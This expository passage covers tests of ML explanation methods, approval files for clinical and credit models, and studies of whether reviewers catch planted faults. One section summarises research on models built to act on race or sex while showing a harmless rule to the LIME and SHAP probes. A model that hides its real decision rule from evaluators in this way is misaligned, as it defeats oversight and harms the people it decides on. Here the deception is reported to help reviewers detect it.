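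One of their experiments shows what LIME can contribute to a review. They trained a model to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were in the atheism group. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57%. The original test had not revealed the fault because its messages had the same headers.

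Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on small, readable models that used at most ten words from any book or DVD review. LIME found more than 90% of the words those models used. Any applicant can easily repeat this check, although success on a small model does not guarantee success on a large neural network.

### Heat maps

The simplest heat map colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This can miss the most obvious evidence, because once a crack in a vial is plain to see, making it slightly plainer hardly affects the score.

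Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). If *x* is how visible the crack is, the score rises from 0 with no crack to 0.993 at *x* = 1. The gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034, so the map would show the crack as nearly irrelevant.

A method called integrated gradients starts from a blank image, gradually changes it into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. In this example it recovers the full 0.993. But it multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the pixel's values in the real and blank images, so if the blank image is black, a black particle in a vial gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey recommend starting from a blurred or average image instead.

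Three other methods often appear in files. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer, where the network has combined pixels into larger patterns, to produce a coarse map of regions. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop traces the score back through the network and discards negative values on the way.

### Removing the important features

The most direct test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this with inputs chosen at random. If the explanation is faithful, removing its top inputs should change the output much more than removing random ones. If the vial model still rejects a vial after an engineer has digitally erased the highlighted crack, the heat map does not show everything that led to the rejection.

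Erasing a patch might change the model's output only because the training images included no vials with grey squares on them. A stricter test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model without the inputs marked as important and checks whether accuracy falls by more than it does after random removals. This avoids testing a model on unfamiliar images, but retraining takes a lot of computation, and the test examines a different model from the one awaiting approval. The new model may also use a related input in place of a missing one.

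In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) changed inputs slightly instead of removing them. They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets and kept those with errors within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then explained these models with SHAP and LIME.

| How often the explanation was misleading | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
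|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top input did not move the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| An input ranked as irrelevant still affected the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs were out of proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The rankings were far better than chance. Some of the mismatch in the last row is expected because even an exact SHAP value does not equal the effect of changing one input. The middle row matters more for approval. A low score is weak evidence that a model ignores an input such as age or postcode. An applicant who claims in the file that the model ignores an input should vary that input directly and show that the outputs stay the same.

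SHAP scores for a language model's internal features can also correlate only weakly with the features' measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found correlations of 0.26 to 0.28.

### Randomising the model

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should look very different from an explanation of the trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test explanation methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, and compared the heat maps before and after.

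When every weight in the network was random, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backprop maps, and maps that combined Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. Both closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. They could show a reviewer where a vial's edges were, but not why the network rejected the vial.

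In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but the areas marked as counting for and against the answer no longer matched those in the original map. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed this, so a reviewer should ask for a measure of similarity as well as the images.

The researchers also retrained networks on data with shuffled labels. An applicant can do the same with decision trees. A model trained on shuffled diagnoses can memorise its training cases but cannot learn what the disease looks like. If its explanations match the real model's, reviewers can learn nothing from them about how the real model makes a diagnosis.

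These experiments are eight years old and used the image networks of the time, but the test still works as a first filter. A clear failure is a good reason to reject a method for that task. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model, since a map can change completely when the model changes and be wrong both times. The choice of images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, where only one object determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. The applicant should therefore run the test on images from the intended use rather than rely on a published result.

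### Planting a shortcut

The ruler in the melanoma photographs and the code on the vials were shortcuts, features that predicted the answer in the data but had nothing to do with the disease or defect. An applicant can test whether an explanation method would reveal a shortcut by creating one on purpose. The developers add a mark to the training images from one group, train a copy of the model, confirm that the copy relies on the mark, and check whether the explanations highlight it.

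Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the answer associated with that shortcut. For the sound models used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%.

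Heat maps revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blur. They sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the model did not use. When the inspected images did not contain the shortcut, the maps could not reliably distinguish a faulty model from a sound one. A reviewer who studies only X-rays without the shortcut may therefore miss the problem.

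*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and reached the more favorable conclusion that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It would still be unwise to rely on this finding for approval without testing the particular method and model.

According to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions tend to follow what stands out in an image, whether or not it helps with the task. This may explain the false alarms. The paper questions a well-known case in which a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark did occur mostly with one class, but the highlighting alone did not prove that the method had detected this link.

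The same doubt applies to the heat maps that highlighted the etched codes. To show that the model relied on the codes, the company should also cover them, or photograph vials with particles but no codes, and see whether the model's decisions change.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar check for text. It finds training examples that contain a suspicious phrase but belong to the opposite class from the one the phrase suggests. If the model misclassifies these more often than examples without the phrase, it probably relies on the phrase. The method then tests this further by editing texts.

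Applicants can also vary the strength of a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) increased the rate of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in ten steps. Its proposed attribution method assigned less importance to the real content of the images as the classifier grew more dependent on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. This is stronger evidence than passing a single test, because the explanation has to track gradual changes in the model.

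A method that finds a planted ruler may still miss a difference in brightness between images from two clinics. The developers should plant a shortcut that resembles the faults they think most likely, and perhaps another that is hard to see.

### Repeating the explanation

If a loan applicant's income changes by a few euros and her predicted risk stays the same, the main reasons given for the prediction should normally stay the same too. If they don't, an operator may give two similar customers different reasons for the same decision, and a reviewer cannot tell which reason to believe.

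Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured this for six language models that classified film reviews and news articles. Two were encoders, which read a whole text and assign it to a class, and four were decoders, the kind of model behind chatbots, which the researchers asked for a label. For each text, they removed one word at a time and recorded which removal reduced the model's confidence most. They then altered the text by introducing typing errors, deleting or shuffling words, substituting synonyms, or translating it into German and back, and repeated the procedure.

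Across 64,800 cases, the most important word changed 47% of the time for encoders and 12.5% for decoders. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the model's answer stayed the same. The largest decoder was the most stable, with the word changing 8% of the time.

How often the top word changed depended heavily on the type of edit. Deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders, while synonyms and back-translation changed it in only 2–3% of cases for both types of model. Some of the changes after deletions may be correct, because the edit can remove the important word itself. LIME did worse than the one-word-at-a-time method on a small set of 180 cases, where the top word changed 74% of the time with LIME and 59% with the other method.

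The decoders in the study were at least fifty times larger than the encoders, so size may account for much of the difference, and the result does not show that decoders are inherently easier to explain. An explanation method can also be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a method that named the first word of every text would be perfectly stable but useless for explaining the model's output.

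For images, an engineer could move the camera slightly or dim the light. Sarpong and Commey describe older attacks in which almost invisible changes to an image transformed the heat map but barely affected the prediction. Such changes are unlikely to occur by accident in a factory, but they show that a stable prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation.

### Comparing methods

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same output, hoping the methods will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

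The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work with patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which work with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

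When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. An applicant who uses an arbitrary rule could choose whichever explanation looks best in the file.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, two SHAP explanations of the same prediction can differ because they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output, group the inputs the same way, and use the same baseline and treatment of missing inputs. The applicant should also increase the number of samples to see whether the difference is only noise. If the methods still disagree, the removal test can help decide between them.

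Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weaker evidence that an explanation is true than it seems, because both methods explain a model by running it on artificial cases and can fail together. Someone who wants to hide a rule the model uses can exploit this.

### Models built to mislead

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex when applied to real people. To disguise this bias, they made the models follow a harmless rule on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. This was possible because the artificial cases often combine facts in ways that real records do not, which makes them easy to recognise.

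The team used data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German borrowers. With the simplest disguise, LIME ranked an innocent input first instead of the sensitive one in 100%, 100% and 91% of test cases respectively. SHAP failed to rank the sensitive input first in 84%, 100% and 85%. A more elaborate disguise fooled SHAP less often, but still in about two-thirds of cases or more. Later work, including *SHLIME* (2025), has tried to make both methods harder to fool.

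An internal validator who can read the code and retrain the model has a good chance of finding such a disguise. An outside reviewer who can only send cases to the model and receive answers is easier to fool. But the disguised models still applied the biased rule to real people. A reviewer who compared the models' decisions for real applicants with similar finances would clearly see the difference between men and women or between racial groups, without using any explanation method.

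The experiment matters even for honest applicants, who are the majority, because a model built without any intent to deceive can also behave differently on artificial cases than on real ones. Its explanation will then describe behaviour that no customer or patient ever encounters.

### A minimum set of tests

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions. It includes the method's settings and known weaknesses, at least one randomisation test, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. An approval file should include more than this, because people will act on the model's outputs. In *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring*, du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer suggest that banks add tests based on Shapley values to their existing validation process. Banks could add the tests below to the same process.

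1. **Settings.** State the model version, the output explained, how the method groups the inputs, the baseline, how the method fills in missing inputs, the number of samples and the random seeds. For LIME, include how well the formula fits.
2. **Removal.** Compare the effect of removing the top inputs with that of removing random ones. Directly vary any input that the file describes as irrelevant.
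3. **Randomisation.** Randomise the weights of a neural network, or retrain another kind of model on shuffled labels. Report a similarity score as well as examples.
4. **A planted shortcut.** Train one copy of the model with a plausible shortcut and one without. The explanation should highlight the shortcut only in the copy that uses it.
5. **Repetition.** Rerun the method with new random seeds and with small, realistic changes to the inputs. Report how often the main reasons change while the output does not.
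6. **A second method.** Use matching settings, and include the cases where the two methods disagree most.
7. **Real records.** Check the most important claims without using an attribution method, for example by comparing similar applicants from different districts or photographing vials without codes.

The applicant should agree on the pass marks with the reviewer before running the tests. The cases should include a random sample, known errors, outputs close to the decision threshold and every important subgroup, since an explanation that is faithful for typical borrowers can be wrong for unusual ones. For the bank's tree model, most of this takes a few days of computing. Planting a shortcut in the vial model takes longer, because someone has to prepare the images and train two more networks.

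If an attribution fails the removal or randomisation test, the applicant should leave it out of the case for approval and record the failure. Keeping it as an "illustration" would be worse than giving no explanation, because a reviewer might accept the illustrated reason and stop looking for the real one.

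## Writing the file that reviewers read

The approval file is the set of documents a reviewer uses to judge the model, including the explanations and their test results. The reviewer may never meet the developers, so it should be possible to check each statement in the file against the evidence without their help.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that warns of clinical deterioration on its ordinary wards. Every hour, the model would estimate each patient's risk from their vital signs and test results. Its nurses currently use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Definitions of deterioration vary, as *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* notes. One recent definition is an acute worsening that substantially raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. The hospital cannot count such cases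 from its records, so it defines deterioration in its file as death or emergency transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

### What goes in, and in what order

| Part of the file | What the reviewer needs | The hospital's entry, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Intended and excluded uses** | Who uses the model, for which patients and which decision | Nurses on adult general wards; not for children, maternity patients or end-of-life care |
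| **2. Data and known gaps** | Sources, dates, definitions and who is missing | 60,000 admissions to two hospitals, 2021–2024; few dialysis patients |
| **3. Design choices and rejected alternatives** | Why this model, and how simpler ones did | Several hundred decision trees; NEWS and an additive model found fewer patients for the same number of warnings |
| **4. Performance by subgroup** | Results with numbers of cases and margins of error | Results by age, sex, ward and time of day |
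| **5. Explanation evidence** | The explanations and how they did in their own tests | SHAP values, with removal and shuffled-label results |
| **6. Known failures** | What the model gets wrong, and any pattern in the errors | Misses patients whose heart drugs keep their pulse low |
| **7. The operator's role** | What people see, must do and may overrule | A nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes of a warning |
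| **8. Plan for use** | Stages, checks and who can stop the model | Silent trial, then one ward; a named doctor can switch it off |

The intended use comes first because the reviewer judges everything else against it. Known failures come before the operator's role because the procedure has to deal with them. If the model misses patients on certain heart drugs, part 7 should require nurses to keep calculating NEWS for those patients.

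A cover page should give the exact model version and the decision the applicant wants. Every result in the file should carry the same version number.

Regulators may want a different arrangement. The FDA asks applicants to describe the training data under "Software Description" and the test data under "Performance Testing", and to point out and justify any differences between them. It also asks for a description detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. An applicant can keep one master file and add an index for each regulator.

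Internal auditors at the Italian bank UniCredit organise their checks by the stages of a model's life. De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* that reviews focused on the algorithm or ethics can overlook how the bank uses the model in lending. A file that ends with the test results can lead reviewers to overlook this too.

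### A model card

A model card is a short summary of a model. The FDA's draft guidance includes a completed example for imaginary software that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. The FDA does not require a card and designed this one mainly for the public summary of an application. An abridged version follows, with the question each field helps a reviewer answer.

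| Field | Entry in the FDA's example | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Disease X Screening Model, version 1.0.1, December 2023; a neural network | Which model am I judging? |
| Users and indications | Healthcare professionals; screens patients over 22; not a diagnosis on its own | What would approval allow? |
| Clinical workflow | Helps decide who needs follow-up, such as a heart ultrasound | What happens after an output? |
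| Reference standard | Heart ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG | How does the company know who was ill? |
| Test data | 25,000 patients from five health systems; excludes patients with pacemakers | Do the test patients resemble future patients? |
| Results | Finds 84% of patients with the disease; clears 83% of those without it; 55.3% of positive results are correct | Does it perform well enough? |
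| Risks and gaps | Only 10% of participants were under 40 | Where might it fail? |
| Deployment and monitoring | One-month trial at each site; automatic performance check every six months | Who will notice if it gets worse? |
| Development data | 30,000 patients from two hospital networks | What did the model learn from? |

Comparing the fields is more useful than reading them one at a time. The test excluded patients with pacemakers, but the indications for use don't exclude them. Approving the indications as written would let doctors use the software on patients for whom the card contains no evidence. The company should either test the software on these patients or exclude them from the intended use.

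The 55.3% figure also depends on how common the disease is. In the test, 20% of patients had it. If only 5% of a clinic's patients had it, the software would correctly flag 42 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 162, so only 21% of its positive results would be right. The card gives the 20% figure for the development data but not for the test.

The results by race, age, ECG machine and hospital are elsewhere in the public summary. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients made up 0.3% of the test, or about 75 people. If a fifth of them had the disease and the software caught 13 of those 15 cases, its true detection rate for this group could still plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The card includes a warning about patients under 40, of whom there were about 2,500, but does not mention this much smaller group.

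The card has no field for explanations, rejected designs or individual errors, and the FDA left two fields blank in the example. A card is a good first page for a file, but a reviewer who has only the card cannot tell whether the evidence justifies approval.

### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out that argument. It starts with a top claim, breaks that claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The international standard definition, quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), also requires the case to state its assumptions. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), European safety engineers have used such cases for decades.

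Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide safety case patterns for machine learning. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses them in a complete published case for a model that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake. The case's top claim is that the model meets its safety requirements under the stated driving conditions. One branch of the argument covers how the team developed the model, and another covers how it is deployed. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes two large industrial cases, one with 317 elements for a car's cruise control and one with 506 for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system.

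The hospital's case can be much shorter. Its top claim is that fewer patients on its adult general wards will come to serious harm if staff use version 2.3 alongside NEWS than if they use NEWS alone.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **A. The model finds more deteriorating patients than NEWS for the same number of warnings** | Of 200 patients who deteriorated last year, the model would have warned of 160 and NEWS of 130 | Next year's patients may differ |
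| **B. It works for every main group** | Results by age, sex and ward | Only 12 of the 200 were on dialysis |
| **C. Warnings come early enough to help** | Half came at least nine hours ahead | Staff may already have known |
| **D. Staff respond** | In drills, nurses reached the patient in time in 46 of 50 cases | A drill is easier than a busy night |
| **E. Earlier treatment prevents harm** | Published studies of warning scores | The studies disagree |
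| **F. The model causes no serious new harm** | Nurses keep calculating NEWS; about three false warnings per ward each day | Staff may relax when the model is silent |

### Attacking the weakest link

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and often write it as an "unless" clause. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. The paper's list of defeaters, drawn from six published safety arguments, can serve as a checklist. It includes training data that omit local conditions, measures that miss what matters, and the assumption that something is safe because nobody has seen it fail.

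The hospital's reviewer first asks whether the top claim would follow if all six sub-claims were true. It would, more or less, so she looks for a sub-claim that matters a lot and has weak support. She chooses C because the explanation evidence in part 5 of the file made her suspicious. One of the model's most important inputs is whether a doctor has ordered an urgent lactate test, a blood test often used when doctors suspect a serious infection, so the model may be detecting the doctor's worry.

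She asks the hospital to check when staff first acted on each of the 160 patients:

1. In 90 cases, staff had ordered urgent tests or called a senior doctor before the model's warning. That leaves 70.
2. In 20 of those, the warning came less than four hours ahead, which the hospital's doctors consider too late to be useful. That leaves 50.
3. NEWS had also given a timely warning for 30 of those. That leaves 20.

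The model might therefore have helped 20 of the 200 patients. The original evidence accurately measured how long the warning came before the crisis, but the claim depended on how long it came before staff noticed.

Real warning scores can also be late. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning came 11 hours ahead for the AI score eCART, eight hours ahead for NEWS and only one hour ahead for EDI, another AI score. Nobody knows the ideal lead time, so the hospital should justify its choice of four hours.

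The hospital can retrain the model without test orders and repeat the analysis. Sub-claim E is harder to repair. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the plan for a new trial, describes limited and inconsistent evidence that conventional warning scores and rapid response teams improve patients' outcomes. The hospital cannot resolve this with old records, but it could run a trial or reduce its top claim to "staff will examine deteriorating patients sooner", which it can measure. If it reduces the claim, the reviewer would have to decide whether earlier examination is enough to justify the false warnings.

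### Recording the doubts that remain

Some reviewers count how many doubts the applicant has resolved, writing five out of six as 5|6. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. If the unresolved doubt is that staff already know about most of the patients, resolving the other five hardly matters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) more sensibly ties confidence to the severity of the doubts as well as their number.

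The file should therefore describe each serious doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a form based on six questions. For the lactate problem, it might read:

- **What?** Many warnings may come after staff have already acted.
- **Who raised it?** The independent reviewer, an intensive care doctor.
- **When?** During the review of version 2.3.
- **Where does it apply?** Sub-claim C, on all general wards.
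- **Why does it matter?** The model may have helped only 20 of 200 patients.
- **How did the hospital respond?** It retrained the model without test orders, as version 2.4. Some vital signs may still reflect staff concern, because nurses measure worrying patients more often. The hospital will reopen the question if the silent trial shows the same pattern.

The form also keeps arguments that reviewers rejected, so later reviewers do not have to repeat the discussion. Its designers tried it on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

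In a medical example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) similarly puts doubts beside the evidence. The paper examines a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Festor and colleagues defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure, and retrained the model with a penalty for each. The retrained model chose such decisions 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the 21,489 times human doctors did. Beside this result in their table, they note that doctors have no clear threshold for low blood pressure. A reviewer should add that the counts come from the training data and cover only the decisions that the penalty targeted. The result is therefore good evidence that the penalty worked, but weak evidence that the model is safe in other respects. Festor and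 colleagues call the approach necessary but not sufficient.

### When a vendor withholds information

If the hospital buys its model, the vendor may refuse to share the code, the training data or the method. Records of use may be incomplete too. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result.

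The hospital should first ask for what the vendor can provide without revealing confidential information. A vendor that will not release patient records can still state which hospitals and years they came from, how it defined deterioration, and how well the model performed in each age group. In England, the hospital also has a right to the manufacturer's clinical safety case report. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that this report covers the known risks, the controls built into the product and any controls the buyer must carry out. The hospital must then assess the risks in its own setting. Many hospitals do not seem to do this. Researchers quoted by BMJ Group (2026) concluded that NHS organisations in England were "systematically failing to comply" with digital safety standards.

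If the vendor's documents leave important questions open, the hospital has three further options.

| Option | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Access by contract** to documents, test results, version history and notice of changes | What the vendor did, and which version the hospital is using | Whether the documents are accurate, or how the model will do on local patients |
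| **Inspection by an independent assessor** who signs a confidentiality agreement | Whether the code and data match the vendor's description; whether the test data were separate | Local performance, or anything about later versions |
| **Testing from outside** on the hospital's own past patients | Local accuracy, weak subgroups, lead time, and how outputs change when inputs change | How the vendor built the model, or what it will do in situations the test lacks |

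Testing a model from outside can be very informative. In the comparison of warning scores, NEWS, which staff can calculate without a computer, did better than two of the three AI scores. A hospital could make the same comparison with only the scores and its patients' records, and it might find that it does not need the vendor's model.

The size of the test limits what the hospital can learn. With 200 deteriorating patients and a model that catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points. For a subgroup of 20 such patients, it is about 18 percentage points. The vendor may also have trained the model on the hospital's own records. If so, the results will look too good. The hospital should get a written answer about this before the test.

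For a model that could cause serious harm, the hospital should combine outside testing with contractual access, since a good test result soon loses its value if the vendor can change the model without telling anyone. An assessor is worth the cost when the main doubt is about something hidden, such as whether the inputs include doctors' orders. If the vendor refuses everything, including a test, the reviewer has no basis for approving the model.

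### Common faults and how to find them

An intended-use statement such as "supports clinical decision-making" is vague enough to cover almost anything. A reviewer can test the statement by describing a few borderline patients, such as a 17-year-old on an adult ward, and asking two people on the applicant's team whether the model is meant for each patient. If the two disagree, the applicant needs to rewrite the statement.

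**Misleading accuracy figures.** *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes a sepsis model that cleared 98% of patients without sepsis but found only 26% of those who had it. Overall accuracy would hide the missed cases, as it would with the rare defective vials. Reviewers should ask for the number of correct and incorrect results in each category, so that they can calculate the other accuracy measures themselves.

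The FDA's example wrongly presents a development result as a test result. The Disease X software found 87% of cases in the data used during development and 84% in the final test, but the table comparing it with an older device uses the 87%. The older device found 82%, so using the test result cuts the software's apparent advantage from five percentage points to two.

**The training and test data may overlap.** The same summary lists Hospitals A and B as the source of the development data, and hospitals labelled A and B among the five test sites. The reviewer should ask whether these are the same hospitals. If they are, she can look at the other three sites alone. The software found 84–85% of cases there, so the overlap would not explain its good results.

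**An average can hide a weak group.** The software caught 4,200 of 5,000 cases (84%). It could have caught only 110 of 250 cases (44%) in one group and still reached that total by catching 86% of the rest. Reviewers should look for groups that are missing from the tables as well as groups with poor results. An overall target can also hide a weak site. The study measured the share of positive results that were correct, and required the lower end of the margin of error to be at least 50%. The lower end was 54.1% overall, but at Hospital B, where 51.4% of positive results were correct, it would be about 49%, below the target.

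A model can look more accurate when difficult cases are left out of its results. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. Suppose each app receives 1,000 photographs of diseased skin. The stricter app rejects 200 and detects the disease in 720 of the remaining 800, or 90%. The other rejects 50 and detects it in 808 of the remaining 950, or 85%. If the rejected photographs count as missed cases, the stricter app's rate falls to 72% and the other's to 81%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many cases the applicant left out at each step, and recalculate the results as if the model had got all of them wrong.

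An explanation may describe a different version of the model from the one under review, because developers often produce explanations early and then retrain the model. The reviewer should compare version numbers and dates, but these can be wrong. SHAP explanations also allow an arithmetic check, because the starting value and the inputs' contributions must add up to the model's output. If they add up to a 30% risk for a patient whose risk is 24% in the test results, the explanation may describe another version or use a different scale, such as log odds. The reviewer should ask the applicant before drawing a conclusion. Checking ten randomly chosen cases takes a few minutes.

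## Testing whether reviewers can find faults

A reviewer can approve a faulty model even after reading a complete file with accurate explanations of it. The only way to find out how often this happens is to give reviewers some faulty models and count how many they reject.

### Feeling, predicting and catching errors

After reading an explanation, a reviewer may feel that she understands the model. She may also be able to predict its output for a new case or notice where it goes wrong. Researchers can score her predictions against the model's actual outputs, and they can plant a fault to test whether she finds it. There is no right answer against which to score her feeling of understanding, but many studies ask about it anyway because questionnaires are inexpensive.

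Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both how people felt and how well they predicted an AI's answers. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each with a heat map marking the stretch that supposedly decided how the AI classified it. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they knew the true explanation and could shift the heat map away from it by a chosen amount.

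| Overlap between heat map and true explanation | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

People shown the worst heat maps did little better than guessing, yet more than a third of them thought they understood the AI. Of the 51 people shown perfect heat maps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those could describe the pattern the AI used. An explanation can therefore pass every test of faithfulness and still not help many of its readers.

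Every group in Baer and colleagues' study saw a heat map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 people that included a group without one. Participants whose map highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of what the model used, predicted the model's answers less well than those who saw no map.

### Predicting a model without catching its errors

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice that the output is wrong. The best evidence for this comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions,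 which were the same for everyone.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a warning that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared.

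This result applies to people who use a model on one case at a time, as operators do. The researchers had found the bathroom problem by reading the formula, and they designed the test apartments around it. A reviewer with time to study the formula and look for cases where it would go wrong is in the same position as the researchers, so the experiment is not evidence against using readable models in a review.

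### Experts with the right tools

Professionally trained reviewers can still miss faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each got a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, with either SHAP charts or the curves of an additive model. The researchers had prepared six problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, which is a common way to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

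On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion or confusion. Two of the problems were general questions, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The other four were faults planted in the data, which the 11 participants noticed only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and could not explain it, but concluded that it "makes sense".

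A survey of 197 data scientists used the same models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across the whole survey, only 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness. People did read the additive model's curves more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's output.

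Adebayo and colleagues, who used planted hospital tags and stripes to test heat maps, also tested people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend models that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned only one of two groups that shortcuts were possible. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

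| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked unless reviewers had a warning. That is slightly harsh, since heat maps and concept scores both lowered the typical rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but a 3 is neutral and would not stop anyone from using the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores typically rejected it. The concept scores come from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a named concept, such as stripes, so somebody has to think of the concept first.

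*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, suggests why so many people miss shortcuts. Participants judged models mainly by whether the predictions looked right, even when they had explanations, and a shortcut usually makes the predictions look right on the cases in the file.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

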